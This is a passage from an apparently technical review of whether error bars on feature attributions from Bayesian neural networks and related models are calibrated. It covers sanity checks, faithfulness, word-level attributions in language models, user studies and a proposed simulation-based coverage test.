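A common shortcut is to check whether an interval excludes zero. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) does this for the local Shapley values of three Bayesian models built from trees or rules, on simulated data with ten features. If absent features are filled in independently, a feature with no effect has a true score of zero, so the share of its intervals that exclude zero is the share that miss the true score. When a feature does have an effect, the same share measures only how often the method detects it, since an interval from 5 to 6 excludes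 zero even if the true score is 2.

### Stable explanations that describe the network badly

Narrower 90% intervals are better only if they still contain the right value 90% of the time. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) compares its method, EAGLE, with BayesLIME and a similar method on two financial datasets, and treats EAGLE's narrower 90% intervals as evidence of more reliable attributions. Width alone is not enough evidence of reliability, because simply halving every interval would also do well on this measure.

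An explanation method can also be stable because it ignores the network. Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks among the known problems of attribution methods. The best-known check replaces the trained weights with random ones and tests whether the attribution map changes. If the map hardly changes, the maps from different posterior draws will also be nearly identical, and the error bars will be narrow whether or not the network is certain.

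In a milder example from the Laplace study, LIME with a sparsity penalty produced an all-zero map for 86 of 150 recordings. If every draw gave such a map, the error bars would also be zero, but the explanation would contain no information.

Agreement between draws did not make explanations more faithful to the deployed classifier either. Chen and colleagues covered one stretch of each recording at a time and computed the rank correlation between the stretch's relevance and the resulting drop in probability. The correlation was 0.224 for the ordinary map and 0.129 for the full-network 5% map, a statistically significant difference. Even the ordinary map's correlation is low, although the map is made by the same kind of covering, probably because it averages overlapping windows and discards the signs of the scores. Faithfulness therefore has to be measured directly, on the prediction that the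 map explains.

### Language models

Intervals can fail for text even when the network is fixed. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines models that make decisions about utterances and report rounded probabilities. One model's exact probabilities were unknown, so the experiment used a second model with known probabilities and rounded them in the same way. It then compared 90% intervals for each word's effect on the log-odds with the exact effects.

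The intervals for the effect of removing a word from the full utterance covered 59% of the exact effects in Portuguese and 55% in English. Coverage was 64% and 72% for a version that counts only half of each interaction between two words, as Shapley values do. Two published estimators of uncertain Shapley values did no better. Rounding explains part of the low coverage, because a reported probability of 1.00 means only that the log-odds are above 5.3, so they could be 6 or 20. Even for decisions without this problem, the intervals for removing a word covered only 60% to 68% of the exact effects.

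Error bars on the effects are unnecessary when the model's probabilities are unrounded and the input has at most eight words or other units, because running the model on every combination of units takes at most 256 runs and gives the exact effects. Long prompts have too many combinations for this. Even masking each of 1,000 tokens once under 100 posterior draws takes 100,100 runs, including one unmasked run per draw, and doesn't measure interactions between tokens.

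Deciding what counts as a feature is a harder problem. Suppose a model of film reviews scores "not bad" at 1, "bad" at $-2$, and both "not" and an empty text at 0. The Shapley values are 1.5 for "not" and $-0.5$ for "bad", while the whole phrase gets 1. All three scores are correct, but a reader who sees a precise negative score for "bad" might conclude that the word made the review look worse, when it is part of a compliment. Tokens, words, phrases and sentences each give a different set of targets, and a posterior over weights does not help choose between them.

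### Showing uncertain explanations to people

Accurate error bars are useful only if people act on them sensibly. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues that users' own epistemic uncertainty affects how well they understand explanations. Zhu and colleagues also warn that people may be less willing to accept an explanation that seems uncertain. Lower acceptance would be good if the explanation were wrong, so studies need to measure decisions as well as trust.

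The two user studies in the previous section, with machine-learning students and with medical experts, tested explanations of a prediction's uncertainty, not error bars on ordinary attributions. A direct experiment could use simulated castings with known attributions and ask engineers which feature of the mould to change. One group would see the attributions alone, another would see them with accurate intervals, and a third would see them with intervals seven times too narrow. Comparing the third group with the first would test whether false precision leads to worse decisions than no error bars.

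Zhu and colleagues propose withholding explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high, so that people don't have to interpret a wide interval. This works only as well as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. An approximation that misses a region of weight space would underestimate the uncertainty, and people would then see the explanations that most need a warning.

### A test that would count

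Simulation supplies the true importance, and repetition turns single hits and misses into a coverage rate. A convincing test of the error bars would have five steps:

1. Choose a known function and a distribution of inputs that includes correlated features. Compute the true attributions with the same explainer, baseline and output scale that the test will use.
2. Generate 1,000 training sets with fresh noise, and keep one set of test inputs throughout.
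3. Fit every approximation to every training set, and compute intervals at several nominal levels.
4. Count coverage separately for each feature and input, and report the widths as well.
5. Repeat with more data, with stronger correlations, and with a function that the network cannot represent.

With 1,000 training sets, the standard error of a 95% coverage rate is 0.7 percentage points. With 20, it would be 4.9 points, which is too large to distinguish 95% coverage from 90%.

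The test should come in two versions, because 95% credible intervals aren't guaranteed to have 95% coverage for every fixed truth. *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* (2024) cites this as a known limitation of BNNs. Suppose the true weights in the two-weight example are 2 and 0. The exact posterior gives both attributions a 95% interval of about $1\pm1.4$, which almost always contains the truth. If the true weights are 3 and $-1$, the training data look the same, so the intervals are the same, but they almost never contain the truth. Coverage is 95% only on average over truths drawn from the prior.

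If a new truth is drawn from the prior for every dataset, the exact posterior passes by definition, so the test checks only the approximation. Keeping one realistic truth across datasets also tests the prior and the model. The linear and Gaussian-process formulas of Butler and colleagues are a good place to start because they give the exact distribution of the attributions without a long sampling run.

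Parts of such a test already exist. *Multi-source Stable Variable Importance Measure via Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) tests 95% confidence intervals for a global importance score in six simulated settings, with 1,000 repetitions of each. The intervals covered the true score 94% to 96% of the time, including 94% for a neural network with 57 parameters. They come from large-sample theory, not from a posterior over weights.

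*Efficient Model Compression for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) trained a small BNN on 2,000 cases of $y=(1-\alpha)x_1+\alpha x_2+\varepsilon$. The estimated relevance of $x_2$ rose as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. This shows that the estimate moves in the right direction, but it doesn't test the error bar. The reference measure, the share of the variation in $y$ that $x_2$ explains, is also on a different scale from the estimate. At $\alpha=1$ it reaches only about 0.5, because the noise is as large as the signal, while the relative relevance of $x_2$ should be 1.

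The closest match for local scores is the work of Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*. They replace a feature's value $z$ with plausible values $Z'$, given the other features $x$, and average the squared change in the output of a fixed model $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(Z',x)-g(z,x))^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}\big[g(Z',x)\big]+\big(g(z,x)-\mathbb{E}[g(Z',x)]\big)^2$$

If $g=2z$ and the plausible values have mean 0 and variance 1, the score is 4 at $z=0$ and 8 at $z=1$. With simulated data, Wang and colleagues could compare their estimates with exact scores of this kind. They use Bayesian trees to model which values are plausible, and their credible intervals express uncertainty about this, while the network or other model being explained stays fixed. A BNN's error bars come from varying the network, usually with the distribution of the features held fixed, so a full test would have to vary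 both the network and the distribution.
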